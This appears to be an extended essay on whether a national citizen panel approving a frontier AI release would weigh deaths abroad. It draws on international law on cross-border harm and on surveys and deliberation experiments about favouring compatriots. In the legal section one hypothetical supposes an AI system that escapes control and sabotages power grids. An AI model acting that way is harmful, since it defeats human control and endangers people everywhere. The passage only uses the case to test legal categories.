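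The state of origin and the states it puts at risk must consult in good faith and look for a fair balance of interests. They compare the activity's benefits to the state of origin with the potential harm to the others, and ask whether somebody could do the work more safely elsewhere or by other means. The International Law Commission deliberately gave these factors no fixed weights. It could therefore be difficult to prove that a government had acted unfairly if it consulted the other states but gave foreign deaths much less weight than deaths at home.

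If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead as long as it takes the other states' interests into account. The commission says outright that affected states have no veto. It feared that a state with a veto could block a useful project by refusing to negotiate seriously.

Under the article on public information, states should also tell the people likely to be affected about the risk, including people in other countries, and find out their views. This is the closest the articles come to the all-affected principle. But a government may give the information to the foreign state and leave it to inform its people and ask for their views, and the Pulp Mills judges declined to derive any duty to consult from this article.

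The last relevant duty is **non-discrimination**, which requires a state to give foreigners at risk the same access as its own residents to courts and other procedures for seeking protection or redress. If Americans could ask the panel to protect them from a release, Nigerians could arguably demand the same opportunity. They could not use this rule to demand seats on the panel, because it applies to people seeking protection, not to the choice of who decides.

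### Whether releasing a model has "physical consequences"

The 2001 articles apply only to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". The International Law Commission chose this phrase to exclude damage from monetary and socio-economic policies. Mass unemployment abroad caused by American AI would probably fall outside the articles, even if it did more harm than a chemical spill.

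Deaths in a pandemic are physical, but the articles also require the harm to flow from a physical quality of the activity itself. The commission gives the example of a weapons stockpile. Storing explosives creates an inherent risk of disastrous accident, which the articles cover. They don't cover the use of the weapons in a war, because storing them doesn't entail that somebody will use them.

The example splits AI risks awkwardly between misuse and loss of control. If a criminal abroad used a released model to design a pathogen, the developer's government could say that the harm came from the criminal's choice, as with the weapons. A system that escaped control and sabotaged power grids would look more like the exploding stockpile. Even then, a government could argue that software has no dangerous physical property. Others could reply that frontier AI runs on physical machines in identifiable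 data centres, and that the danger comes from what those machines do. Neither argument is clearly right, and no international court has ruled on either.

*'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) avoids the problem by relying on the customary duty behind the articles. It argues that the physical limit was a practical choice for one drafting project and that the custom is wider. It cites cases and surveys that recognised lost revenue, anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people as harm. These examples show that the harm need not be physical, but the difficulty with a catastrophe caused by software is that the cause of the deaths may not be physical. The Corfu Channel rule is probably the better legal basis because it has no physical test.

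Coco and Dias think a state can be presumed to know of harm that follows from using AI systems in situations unlike their training, because such systems are well known to fail there. For especially dangerous applications, they want states to take the utmost care even where the chance of error is slight. The safeguards they propose include impact assessments, testing, continued oversight and regulation. A state could do all of this without asking anyone abroad for permission.

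They also hold that a state breaches the no-harm duty only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victims. On that reading, the main remedy for an AI catastrophe would come too late for most of its victims. The procedural duties are more useful here because a state can breach them before any harm occurs. In 2015, for instance, the ICJ found that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully by building a road along the Nicaraguan border without first assessing the risk, although Nicaragua had not proved significant damage.

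Other lawyers start from human rights. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must already regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. In their view, precaution is a general principle of international law, so states cannot excuse inaction by saying the probability is uncertain, and the right to life requires governments to act against threats from private companies as well as from their own officials. Both claims can be challenged, since lawyers still disagree about the legal status of precaution, and the United States has long denied that the main human rights treaty it has joined protects people outside its territory. If the argument succeeds, states must reduce the risk, but each may still decide alone how much to accept.

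Luo (2026) makes a narrower proposal about hostile AI operations that fall short of armed force. It would use due diligence as the legal structure and oversight of computing power, such as checks on who rents large amounts of it, as the practical tool. That would give "reasonable care" some definite content, because a government and its neighbours could point to specific checks it had made or skipped.

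The law may become clearer, because the International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, told the commission that courts and states have used due diligence, prevention and the no-harm rule almost interchangeably. Several states want a duty that reaches beyond the environment and has no threshold of significant harm. Oyarzábal warns against generalising too quickly from environmental law and asks whether a duty rooted in territory and neighbourly relations suits dangers with no clear location. Frontier AI is a good example.

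### Hinkley Point C and the Swiss repository

European countries have gone further than the general law. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on environmental impact assessment across borders, requires a government to notify neighbouring countries of projects likely to cause them significant harm, no later than it informs its own public. The government must give people in the affected area a chance to take part in the assessment equivalent to the one its own public has. It must take due account of their comments but can still approve the project. Neither the United States nor China is a party.

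Britain approved the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant in Somerset in 2013 without formally notifying Ireland under the treaty, because ministers had concluded that the plant was unlikely to have significant effects abroad. An Taisce, an Irish heritage and environmental charity, challenged the approval in the English courts. It argued that a severe accident would reach Ireland and that Britain had to consult unless it could rule out such an accident. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2014. It accepted that a severe accident was too improbable to count as a likely effect, and that ministers could rely on Britain's nuclear regulators to keep the risk that low.

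The committee that reviews compliance with the Espoo Convention took the opposite view in 2016. It found that Britain should have notified countries that might be affected, because a major accident could not be ruled out and its effects could cross borders. It recommended that Britain ask those countries whether they still wanted to be notified, and that Britain consider halting work in the meantime. Construction continued, and Irish councils displayed the documents and collected comments in 2018, five years after the approval.

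Two competent bodies read the word "likely" differently in the same case. For an AI catastrophe, the choice of reading could determine whether outsiders are consulted at all. Under the English court's approach, a panel that put the risk at 1 in 10,000 might decide that it was too small to mention abroad, even with 820 million lives at stake. The committee's approach is better suited to rare disasters because it takes the size of the possible harm into account. It also prevents a government from using its own optimism about safety as a reason not to consult people who might not share that optimism.

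Switzerland's federal government gave some foreigners seats in the regional conferences it set up while looking for a site to bury the country's nuclear waste. The conferences were made up of local authorities, organisations and residents around the candidate areas. Several of these areas lie close to the Rhine border, and nearby German municipalities sent members too. These members could question officials, discuss where the surface buildings should stand and help formulate the region's position.

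The German members have little influence over the main decision, because the conferences only advise and safety findings determine which rock is suitable. The Swiss government and parliament decide on the licence, and Swiss citizens can then force a national referendum in which the Germans have no vote. Swiss host communities have no veto either, so German members have only slightly less influence than Swiss members inside the conferences, but the Swiss members can object again by voting in a referendum.

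The arrangement also depended on geography. Officials could invite the towns within a defined area around a proposed repository, and most of those towns were Swiss. The equivalent area for a frontier AI release would be the whole world, where the host country's residents are a small minority. The Swiss case is therefore good evidence that foreigners can sit in an official national process without displacing its government, but weak evidence for how to allocate foreign seats on an AI panel.

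### The Large Hadron Collider suit

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, who lived in Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, who lived in Spain, asked a federal court in Honolulu to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which was about to start operating near Geneva. The collider is a ring of magnets 27 kilometres long that smashes particles together. The two men believed it could destroy the Earth by creating microscopic black holes that would grow, or strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

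The court had no practical power over CERN, the European laboratory that built the collider, so Wagner and Sancho relied on the United States' contribution of about $531 million to the project. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major federal actions". In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, Wagner and Sancho asked for an order halting work until the agencies had studied the project's effects.

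Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and was only an observer at CERN, with no control over the collider. Its funding was not a major federal action, so the court had no jurisdiction.

An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, but on the different ground that Wagner had no standing to sue, because a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury that a court could address. The judges wrote that even if it had been, the feared "destruction of the earth" could not be blamed on American officials' failure to write a report, because CERN, not the US government, ran the machine.

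Neither court ruled on whether the collider was dangerous. Physicists had a strong argument that it was not, because cosmic rays have produced more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without destroying the Earth. The outcome was reasonable, but the claim would have failed on the same legal grounds even if the danger had been real.

In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court turned away a complaint by a German woman who wanted her government to act through CERN against the experiments there. The judges held that she had to explain plausibly how the feared disaster could happen, however large it might be, and that general distrust of physicists was not enough.

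In a suit over an American AI release, the developer, unlike CERN, would be within the court's reach, and a formal approval by a federal panel would look much more like a federal action than a minority contribution did. Challengers could also quote warnings from the industry's own leaders, whereas CERN's scientists had insisted that their machine was safe. There is no AI equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument. But the rule against speculative injury would remain a serious obstacle, since someone facing a 1-in-100,000 chance of death may never be harmed. Non-discrimination would not help a Nigerian plaintiff much, because if American courts refuse to hear Americans about such a risk, they can refuse foreigners on equal terms.

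### Agreement between governments

A foreign government would also have trouble getting a court to hear its case. The Trail tribunal existed because both countries had agreed to it, and Argentina could sue Uruguay because a treaty between them allowed it. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China does not accept it either. Other states could ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on AI, as they did on climate change, but the United States could ignore the opinion.

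International law recognises consent when a state gives it. If Nigeria's government validly agreed to an American release, Nigeria could not later complain that the release had violated its rights, so long as the United States kept to the terms Nigeria had accepted. Such agreements are common for shared rivers and border installations. They give the people at risk a representative who can bargain for better safeguards or a share of the benefits, which an American panel member speaking on their behalf could not do.

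Whether the Nigerian government's agreement would count as consent by Nigerians depends on how far it can give up a claim that belongs to each of them. The American panel faces the same difficulty at home. A government that its people can vote out has a better case than a dictatorship, but either one's agreement is generally valid under international law. The law requires the United States to assess the danger to other countries, warn them, listen to them in good faith and take reasonable care, but not to seek their agreement. The United States could do everything required, hear an objection from every other government and still lawfully let the panel's approval stand.

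## Surveys and experiments on how people weigh harm to foreigners

International law doesn't fix how much a government must count deaths abroad, so the panel's members would largely decide that for themselves. The foreign weight, *w*, is how much a person counts a harm to a foreigner if the same harm to a compatriot counts as 1. An American with a weight of 1 counts a death in Lagos as much as a death in Chicago, while one with a weight of 0 doesn't count the death in Lagos at all.

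counted harm = harm at home + *w* × harm abroad

In the earlier example, the release causes about 3,420 expected deaths in the United States and 78,580 elsewhere, and its benefit to Americans is worth 10,000 lives. A member with a weight of 0 approves it and a member with a weight of 1 refuses. The answer changes where the counted harm equals the benefit:

3,420 + *w* × 78,580 = 10,000, so *w* = 6,580 ÷ 78,580 ≈ 0.08

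At that weight, about twelve foreign deaths count as much as one American death. A member can therefore favour Americans heavily and still vote no. But the threshold rises with the domestic benefit. If the release were worth 50,000 lives to Americans, any member with a weight below 0.59 would approve it.

The example leaves out benefits abroad, which a member should multiply by the same weight. If people abroad gained the equivalent of 40,000 lives, the threshold would rise from 0.08 to 0.17. The formula also gives all foreigners the same weight, although an American may care more about Canadians than about Iranians. Finally, it assumes that a million deaths matter a million times as much as one.

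### Sharing money with foreigners

The largest study, *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025), used a Gallup survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Respondents split a hypothetical $1,000 between a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world, assuming both had the same standard of living. Other questions asked them to split money between a relative, friend or neighbour and a stranger from their own country.

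When dividing money between a compatriot and a stranger, respondents favoured the compatriot by a fairly large margin, but they differed widely. Across the questions, 26 per cent always split the money equally, while 17 per cent gave the stranger a fifth or less. The stranger's average share ranged from about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel to 46 per cent in Ethiopia. When the researchers asked some respondents to do what they considered morally right, the splits hardly changed, according to VoxEU's *Moral universalism*. Most people who favoured compatriots therefore seem to have thought it was right to do so.

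Inferring a foreign weight from a split requires an assumption about the value of money. If each extra dollar matters less the more a person has already received, so that doubling a gift always adds the same value, the respondent's weight is the foreigner's share divided by the compatriot's. Someone who gives the foreigner $200 and the compatriot $800 has a weight of 0.25, and the panel's threshold of 0.08 corresponds to giving the foreigner $77. But if every dollar matters equally, anyone with a weight slightly below 1 should give the compatriot everything. The same split can therefore fit very different weights.

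Boyer Kassem and Duchene, in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, suggest that respondents may adjust for what money buys in different countries, or picture a foreigner from a country about as rich as their own. Either would make the split a poor guide to how much they care about foreigners in general.

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) studied cooperation among 18,411 participants using a prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 10 units and chose how many to give to a partner, who faced the same choice. The researchers doubled whatever a player gave. A pair earns the most in total if both players give everything, but each player earns more individually by keeping everything. Participants made 12 decisions, with partners from their own country, from another country or of unstated nationality.

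In all 42 nations, people gave more to compatriots, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The difference was small, averaging about a fifth of a standard deviation (0.23 in the United States, 0.38 in China and 0.06 in Nigeria). The bias varied roughly ten times as much between people in the same nation as between nations. Participants seemed to favour compatriots rather than punish foreigners, although the game gave them no way to inflict a loss on anyone.

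Most of these decisions were hypothetical. In Brazil, India and Poland, Romano and colleagues paid a random group of participants according to their choices, and their bias was about the same as that of unpaid participants. The results still don't measure how much weight people give to foreigners. Participants also expected compatriots to give more in return, so part of the gap may have been due to trust.

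In one experiment in *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2023) gave participants in the United States, China and four other Asian societies about a dollar of real money to divide between themselves and a charity, which could not give anything back. The charity was an environmental one at home in one round and the World Wildlife Fund in New Zealand in the other. Participants who scored lowest on identification with humanity and openness to other cultures gave 27 per cent to the home charity and 25 per cent to the foreign one. The highest scorers gave 34 and 33 per cent. Both groups favoured the home charity by only one or two percentage points, but they were dividing a very small sum.

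### American troops and Iranian civilians

Americans have shown far less concern for foreigners from an enemy country. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, presented Americans with a fictional war against Iran in which the United States could either continue a ground war that would kill 20,000 of its troops or end the war quickly by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. The polling company YouGov questioned a representative sample of 620 people in July 2015, according to Truthout's early account of the research, *Survey reveals public support for nuclear strikes*.

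Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* reports that about 60 per cent of respondents would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid 20,000 American deaths. A person who accepted that exchange by counting lives alone would give a foreign life less than 0.01 of the weight of an American one (20,000 ÷ 2,000,000), well under the panel's threshold.

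*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger version of the experiment, with 2,957 American adults recruited online in 2024. The researchers varied the number of deaths on both sides. The last column below gives the weight under which counting lives alone would favour the strike.

| American deaths prevented | Iranian civilians killed | Share preferring the strike | Foreign weight must be below |
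|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 100,000 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 40,000 | 2 million | 36% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 100,000 | over 20% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 2 million | over 20% | 0.00005 |
| None mentioned | 100,000 | 14% | 0 |
| None mentioned | 2 million | 15% | 0 |

The panel's threshold of 0.08 falls between the first two rows. If respondents had cared only about lives, 36 to 50 per cent would have had weights low enough to approve the AI release, and a narrow majority would have refused it.

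Respondents cared about other things too. In the last two rows the article mentioned no American deaths, only political tension and public opposition to the war, yet about one in seven people still chose the bomb. Some respondents seem to have wanted to punish Iran, which had attacked first in the story. The researchers asked about eight attitudes that they treated as signs of punitiveness, such as support for the death penalty. People who held at least five were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those who held one or none. Republicans supported the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats, but among the most punitive members of each party, 47 per cent supported it. Many people rejected a strike because they feared escalation or opposed any use of nuclear weapons, so their choice doesn't show that they gave much weight to Iranian lives.

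The order of the options mattered as well. Half the participants first considered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half one that would kill 2 million. Both groups then chose again among the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike. Of those who had first considered the smaller strike, 32 per cent chose one of the two strikes, compared with 40 per cent of those who had first considered the larger one. One respondent described the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain". A citizen panel on AI could make the same mistake if officials first showed it a very dangerous release and then offered a less dangerous one as a compromise.

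The Iranian figures don't measure Americans' general view of foreigners. The victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly live in countries that had done nothing to the United States, and nobody on the panel would be choosing to kill them.

### Scarce vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines let researchers study a real shortage in which foreigners were not enemies. Clarke, Roope and colleagues surveyed 8,209 adults in seven rich countries in late 2020 for *Public opinion on global rollout of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021). The share who would donate some of their country's doses to poor countries ranged from 48 per cent in France to 56 per cent in Canada, and no more than 26 per cent in any country would donate none. Most of the others didn't know. In every country, respondents agreed more strongly with prioritising those in greatest need than with prioritising the country that had developed the vaccine.

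Respondents could easily say yes because Clarke and colleagues did not ask whether the donation should come before or after everyone at home had been vaccinated, and Canada had arranged to buy more than nine doses per person.

In *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South*, Steinert, Sternberg and colleagues (2022) surveyed 6,030 people in six European countries who wanted the vaccine and were still waiting for it, which made the sacrifice harder to ignore. Each respondent saw eight pairs of people and chose who in each pair should be vaccinated first. One person lived in the respondent's country and the other in a low-income country, and they also differed in age, employment and risk of dying from COVID-19.

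With the other features held equal, respondents in Spain, Italy, Sweden and France favoured the person in the poor country. Germans favoured the compatriot, and Poles showed no preference. In every country, the candidates' risk of dying mattered more than where they lived. Even in Germany, about 83 per cent of respondents chose a foreigner with a job and a strongly increased risk over an unemployed compatriot of the same age with no increased risk.

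Spaniards may have preferred the foreigner because that person needed the vaccine more, rather than because they have a foreign weight above 1. Steinert and colleagues described the low-income country as having a poor healthcare system.

Timing probably explains part of the German result. Steinert and colleagues surveyed Germany in April 2021, at the peak of its third wave, when only a quarter of its people had received a first dose. They surveyed the other five countries in June, when cases were low and more than half of people had received one. Their German sample was also older and at higher medical risk. *Correlates of support for international vaccine solidarity during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that by the autumn, 48 per cent of 2,019 German adults surveyed favoured giving doses to less developed countries, while 33 per cent favoured using them as boosters at home. Together, the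 two surveys suggest that people are more generous once they feel safe. They don't prove that the underlying weight people give to harm abroad had changed, because giving up a booster is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a first dose.

*Attitudes Toward the Global Allocation of Chinese COVID-19 Vaccines* reports a survey of 10,000 adults in China that fits that explanation. About 76 per cent supported supplying vaccines abroad before China had met its own needs. The country had largely contained the virus at the time.

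### Opinion on AI beyond national borders

The closest recent evidence on AI is about who should regulate it. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory plans, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Plans that put safety first had a 12-point advantage, while international plans beat national ones by only about 3 points.

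The two leading AI powers were the exceptions. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. A Fox News (2026) poll in May found American voters similarly divided, with 51 per cent wanting to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanting to act independently. About six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

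Wanting international rules is different from caring about foreigners. An American could support a treaty only because it would restrain China, or oppose one while believing that the US government should protect people everywhere.

Survey questions about sharing AI's benefits are more relevant. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports on 1,041 people in 64 countries who considered a hypothetical global fund that would share out wealth from AI. Of these, 64 per cent said the fund should serve the poorest regions first, even if AI had not caused their poverty. The participants were mostly under 35 and regular internet users, and the money they were allocating did not yet exist. None of these AI surveys asked people to weigh deaths at home against deaths abroad.

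Broader attitudes can also shift within a year. *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (Hope and Damluji, 2026) describes an annual Ipsos survey of more than 22,000 people in 31 countries. In 2026, respondents were more likely than a year earlier to agree that they felt more like citizens of the world than of their own country, that their taxes should go towards global problems, and that international institutions should be able to enforce solutions. A panel chosen one year might therefore start with different views from a panel chosen the next.

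### From individual answers to a panel's vote

Most of these results are stated attitudes, and people can sound generous in a survey without giving anything up. Governments were less generous than their publics said they wanted to be. When Steinert and colleagues wrote in 2022, the United States had yet to deliver almost half of the doses it had announced for the international vaccine scheme COVAX. Surveys can't show whether voters would have punished the US government for sending the rest.

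In the experiments with real money, participants' choices have financial consequences, but losing part of a dollar is very different from accepting responsibility for a possible catastrophe. The experiments also measure generosity, whereas the panel would decide whether to put people in danger. Someone who feels no duty to send money to Nigeria may still think it wrong to endanger Nigerians, and would then give foreigners more weight on the panel than in the experiment. The low probability of disaster could reduce that weight, since a 1-in-10,000 chance is easier to dismiss than deaths that are certain to happen.

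Even an accurate average weight wouldn't predict a majority vote. Suppose 60 of 100 members have a foreign weight of 0 and the other 40 have a weight of 1. The average is 0.4, nearly five times the threshold, but the panel approves the release by 60 votes to 40. If 60 members have a weight of 0.1 and the rest have 0, the average is only 0.06, but the panel refuses. The vote depends on how many members are above the threshold, and studies that report an average gap between compatriots and foreigners don't give that number.

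Finally, panel members would hear evidence and argue with one another, which might change how much weight they give to harm to foreigners. They would also have a public role that survey respondents lack. An American who privately cares about foreigners might feel obliged to put Americans first on an American panel, especially if the law told members to protect the American public. Cappelen and colleagues found that asking people to do what was right made little difference to how they split money, but they did not tell anyone to act on behalf of a country.

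## Studies of whether deliberation changes that weight

Many theorists of deliberation expect panel members' foreign weight to rise as they hear evidence and argue. Having to give reasons in public pushes people towards reasons that others could accept. A member who wants to approve a release can hardly argue that the deaths don't matter because most will happen abroad. Giving reasons in public also encourages people to try to see a question from someone else's position, which the philosopher Jürgen Habermas called ideal role-taking. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2017), in *Empathy in a Citizen Deliberation Experiment*, note that people empathise most easily with those who resemble them, and suggest that organised discussion could correct this bias.

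On a national panel, however, members only have to persuade compatriots. Every member can accept "It will help American hospitals" as a reason, and nobody from another country is there to object. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that like-minded people who talk only to one another tend to end up with more extreme versions of their original views. If most members already favour compatriots, discussion could strengthen that preference.

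### Groups that compete harder than individuals

Chester Insko, Tim Wildschut and other psychologists have compared how individuals and groups play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues reviewed 130 such comparisons and found that groups were generally more competitive. They attribute this to fear and greed, because groups worry more that the other side will exploit them and are more tempted to exploit it.

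Loyalty seems to be part of the explanation too. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (2015) reports an experiment with 236 female students at the University of Southampton, who sat in cubicles on two sides of a laboratory. Some played for themselves, and others belonged to three-person groups that expected to share their earnings. Each student talked by video for a minute with the person opposite, then chose once whether to cooperate or compete. The researchers told some students that they would later discuss their choice with the people on their own side, and the others that their choice would stay private.

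Among students who expected that discussion, group members competed 50 per cent of the time and individuals 14 per cent. When choices stayed private, the figures were 26 and 17 per cent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Group members were also much more likely than individuals to believe people on their side wanted them to compete.

A panel member who has to defend a vote to other Americans is in a similar position, which is an argument for secret ballots. But the students made a single choice about a small sum, with no briefing or moderator, and faced an opponent who could take advantage of them. Nigerians could not exploit an American panel, so fear would matter less, unless members were thinking mainly about a rival such as China. Members would still be tempted to gain at others' expense.

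### How a deliberative poll works

The best evidence on organised discussion comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to an event that usually lasts a weekend. Participants receive briefing papers that set out competing arguments, discuss them in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts and politicians who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the survey questions again. A control group, which answers the questions but doesn't attend, helps show whether opinion would have changed anyway.

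Participants in a deliberative poll answer individually, without having to agree, and no decision depends on the result. This makes the poll a good way to measure changes of opinion, but participants feel less pressure to compromise and carry less responsibility than members of a citizen panel that has to approve or refuse a release.

### Americans and foreign aid in 2003

In January 2003, two months before the United States invaded Iraq, 343 Americans met in Philadelphia to discuss their country's role in the world. Their answers changed a great deal over the course of the poll, according to Online NewsHour's *Shifts in Public Opinion During the Deliberative Poll* (2003):

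| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The US should spend more on foreign aid | 20% | 53% |
| Problems at home should come before world hunger | 53% | 29% |
| Problems at home should come before the global AIDS epidemic | 50% | 20% |
| The US would not be better off staying at home | 63% | 86% |

Some of this large change has an explanation other than greater concern for foreigners. Before the event, only 19 per cent of participants knew that foreign aid took less than 1 per cent of the federal budget; afterwards, 64 per cent did. Brady, Fishkin and Luskin (2003), in *Informed Public Opinion About Foreign Policy*, link the new support for aid to this discovery. Someone who thought aid took a fifth of the budget could want more of it after learning the true figure, without caring any more about the people who receive it.

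Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar (2004), in *Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy*, give statistical support for this reading. They scored each opinion from 0 to 1 and adjusted for how far each participant's initial opinion was from those of the rest of their discussion group. On aid spending, participants who answered every knowledge question correctly at the end had moved 0.46 further than those who got them all wrong. On fighting poverty and disease abroad, the difference was only 0.03, which could be chance. Participants became more willing to fight poverty too, so something other than the facts in the quiz must have moved them.

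The questions that compare problems at home with hunger or AIDS abroad come closest to measuring *w*, the weight participants give to harm abroad. But participants had learned how common AIDS was in the worst-affected African countries, so they may have raised their estimate of that harm without changing *w*.

The control group in Philadelphia is of limited use because researchers surveyed it only once, at the end, and didn't ask it the question on aid spending. On whether the country should stay at home, participants finished at 0.85 on the internationalist side, compared with 0.68 for the control group. But participants had already scored 0.74 before they deliberated, so more than a third of the gap was probably there from the start.

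A parallel online poll had a better control group, which was surveyed both before and after. The poll's 280 participants met by voice link for an hour twice a week for four weeks. Their support for aid spending rose from 0.31 to 0.41, while the control group finished at 0.29. Their answer on staying at home hardly changed. According to Stanford News Service's *First-ever online deliberative poll reveals informed opinions on worldwide issues*, the share who gave priority to food and medical help for poor countries rose from 51 to 67 per cent, and Fishkin said that participants left looking a little more like "citizens of the world".

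The results give little support to the idea that compatriots harden one another's views. Luskin and colleagues report that only about 40 per cent of the small groups became more extreme when measured against the average participant. About two-thirds of the Philadelphia groups became more extreme when measured against the midpoint of each scale, but most had started on the internationalist side, so this usually meant becoming more internationalist. On aid spending, the average participant moved from just below the midpoint to well above it, the opposite of what Sunstein's argument predicts.

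The answers on Iraq are also relevant because the United States was considering an action that would kill foreigners. If the evidence of banned weapons convinced Washington but not the UN Security Council, 37 per cent of participants supported invading, compared with 46 per cent of the control group. If the evidence convinced both, 77 per cent of participants and 73 per cent of the control group supported it. Deliberation seems to have made Americans more reluctant to act without other countries' agreement. But they may have wanted allies to share the burden, and the Security Council did not represent Iraqis.

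### Europeans and immigration in 2009

Europolis, a deliberative poll held just before the 2009 European Parliament elections, brought 348 people from all 27 EU countries to Brussels for three days to discuss immigration and climate change. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders 2012) compares them with a control group of 729, using interviews from April and August 2009.

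On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' openness to immigration from outside the EU rose from 5.47 to 5.79, while the control group's rose from 5.08 to 5.10. Participants' willingness to put the climate ahead of economic growth rose from 5.87 to 6.32, but the control group's also rose, from 5.56 to 5.80, so about half of the participants' increase might have happened without the event. After adjusting for differences such as education and political leaning, Sanders estimates that taking part raised each score by just under 0.4 points.

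People can become more sympathetic to foreigners and still want strict rules. *More Informed Voters Select a Parliament in Unprecedented Experiment* reports that the share of participants who thought it important for immigrants to commit to the country's way of life fell from 69 to 52 per cent, and support for giving illegal immigrants access to national health care rose from 63 to 71 per cent. But the share who wanted to legalise them stayed at 40 per cent, and support for penalising employers who hired them rose from 74 to 88 per cent.

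Sanders tested five explanations for the shift and found none satisfactory: the kind of people who attended, what they learned, the quality of the discussions, pressure to conform, and the influence of briefing papers, experts and politicians. Smets and Isernia found that participants' beliefs became more complex and nuanced on some issues, but not on immigration. Because the cause of the shift is still unknown, it is hard to say whether a citizen panel on AI would reproduce it.

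Participants in Europolis met people from other countries, as members of the EU's official citizens' panels do. This contact is one likely cause of the change in their attitudes, and a national panel, such as an American one, would not offer it. The share who thought of themselves only as nationals of their own country fell from 72 to 56 per cent, and *Debating Europe, transforming identities* confirms the decline against the control group. However, attitudes also improved slightly towards the immigrants under discussion, who came from outside the EU and had no delegation in Brussels.

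### Finns among Finns

A 2012 experiment in Turku, Finland, is a better guide to how compatriots affect one another's views. Grönlund and colleagues surveyed a random sample of residents about immigration, excluded those with middling views, and invited some of the rest to a day of discussion. The 207 who came received a factual briefing and then talked for about four hours in moderated groups of seven to nine. Some groups contained only opponents of immigration, some only supporters, and some equal numbers of each. Another 369 people served as a control group.

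The researchers measured empathy for immigrants on a scale from 0 to 1 by asking whether people should put themselves in immigrants' position, whether the debate neglected immigrants' opinions, and whether the debate should consider mainly the viewpoint of Finns. The last question is close to the one an AI panel would face.

| Starting view | Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against immigration | Mixed group | 0.39 | 0.47 |
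| Against immigration | Like-minded group | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Against immigration | Control | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| For immigration | Mixed group | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| For immigration | Like-minded group | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| For immigration | Control | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Of these changes, only the rises among opponents in mixed groups and supporters in like-minded groups are too large to attribute to chance. Opponents who talked only to other opponents did not become less empathetic, and on average they became more tolerant of immigration. This is the best evidence against the fear that a national panel would strengthen its members' loyalties. A briefing, discussion rules and a moderator may be enough to prevent that effect.

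The people whose views were most likely to harden may have stayed away. Among the invited opponents of immigration, those who dropped out had scored 0.34 for empathy, compared with 0.41 for those who came. A citizen panel of volunteers could lose the same people, and would then look more generous than the country it represents. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) found no difference in background, thinking or emotional profile between participants who became more extreme and those who became more moderate, so organisers would also have trouble predicting whose views will harden.

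The Finnish participants could also donate €5 of their €90 payment to the Red Cross. Half of the supporters of immigration donated, compared with 28 per cent of the opponents, and 61 of the 85 donors chose the fund for disasters abroad over the domestic one. The donations show that empathy was associated with some generosity, but not that deliberation increased it, because participants received the offer only after the discussion.

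### From aid and immigration to catastrophic risk

Questions about aid and immigrants measure generosity, as the money-sharing experiments do, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how a citizen panel on AI would treat a risk to people abroad.

New information could also push the other way. Americans in 2003 learned that helping foreigners cost less than they had thought. A panel on AI might learn that the benefits to Americans were larger than it had thought. If the briefing persuaded members that the system in the earlier example was worth 20,000 American lives and not 10,000, the threshold would rise from 0.08 to 0.21:

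(20,000 − 3,420) ÷ 78,580 ≈ 0.21

Members with a weight of 0.15 would then switch from no to yes without caring any less about foreigners. There is some evidence that deliberation can improve people's opinion of AI. The EPFL AI Center says that participants in the assembly in French-speaking Switzerland reported a more favourable view of AI afterwards, on average, although there was no control group.

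The Philadelphia poll's agenda also included the rest of the world. Members of an AI panel might not think about people abroad unless somebody raised the subject. The records of national assemblies give some idea of how often members raise it unprompted.

### What national assemblies wrote about people abroad

Britain's emissions harm people in other countries, so a British climate assembly had good reason to discuss that harm. *The path to net zero* sets out the recommendations of Climate Assembly UK, whose 108 members met over six weekends in 2020. Parliamentary committees had asked them how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Parliament had already set that target, so nobody asked the assembly how much harm to people abroad was acceptable.

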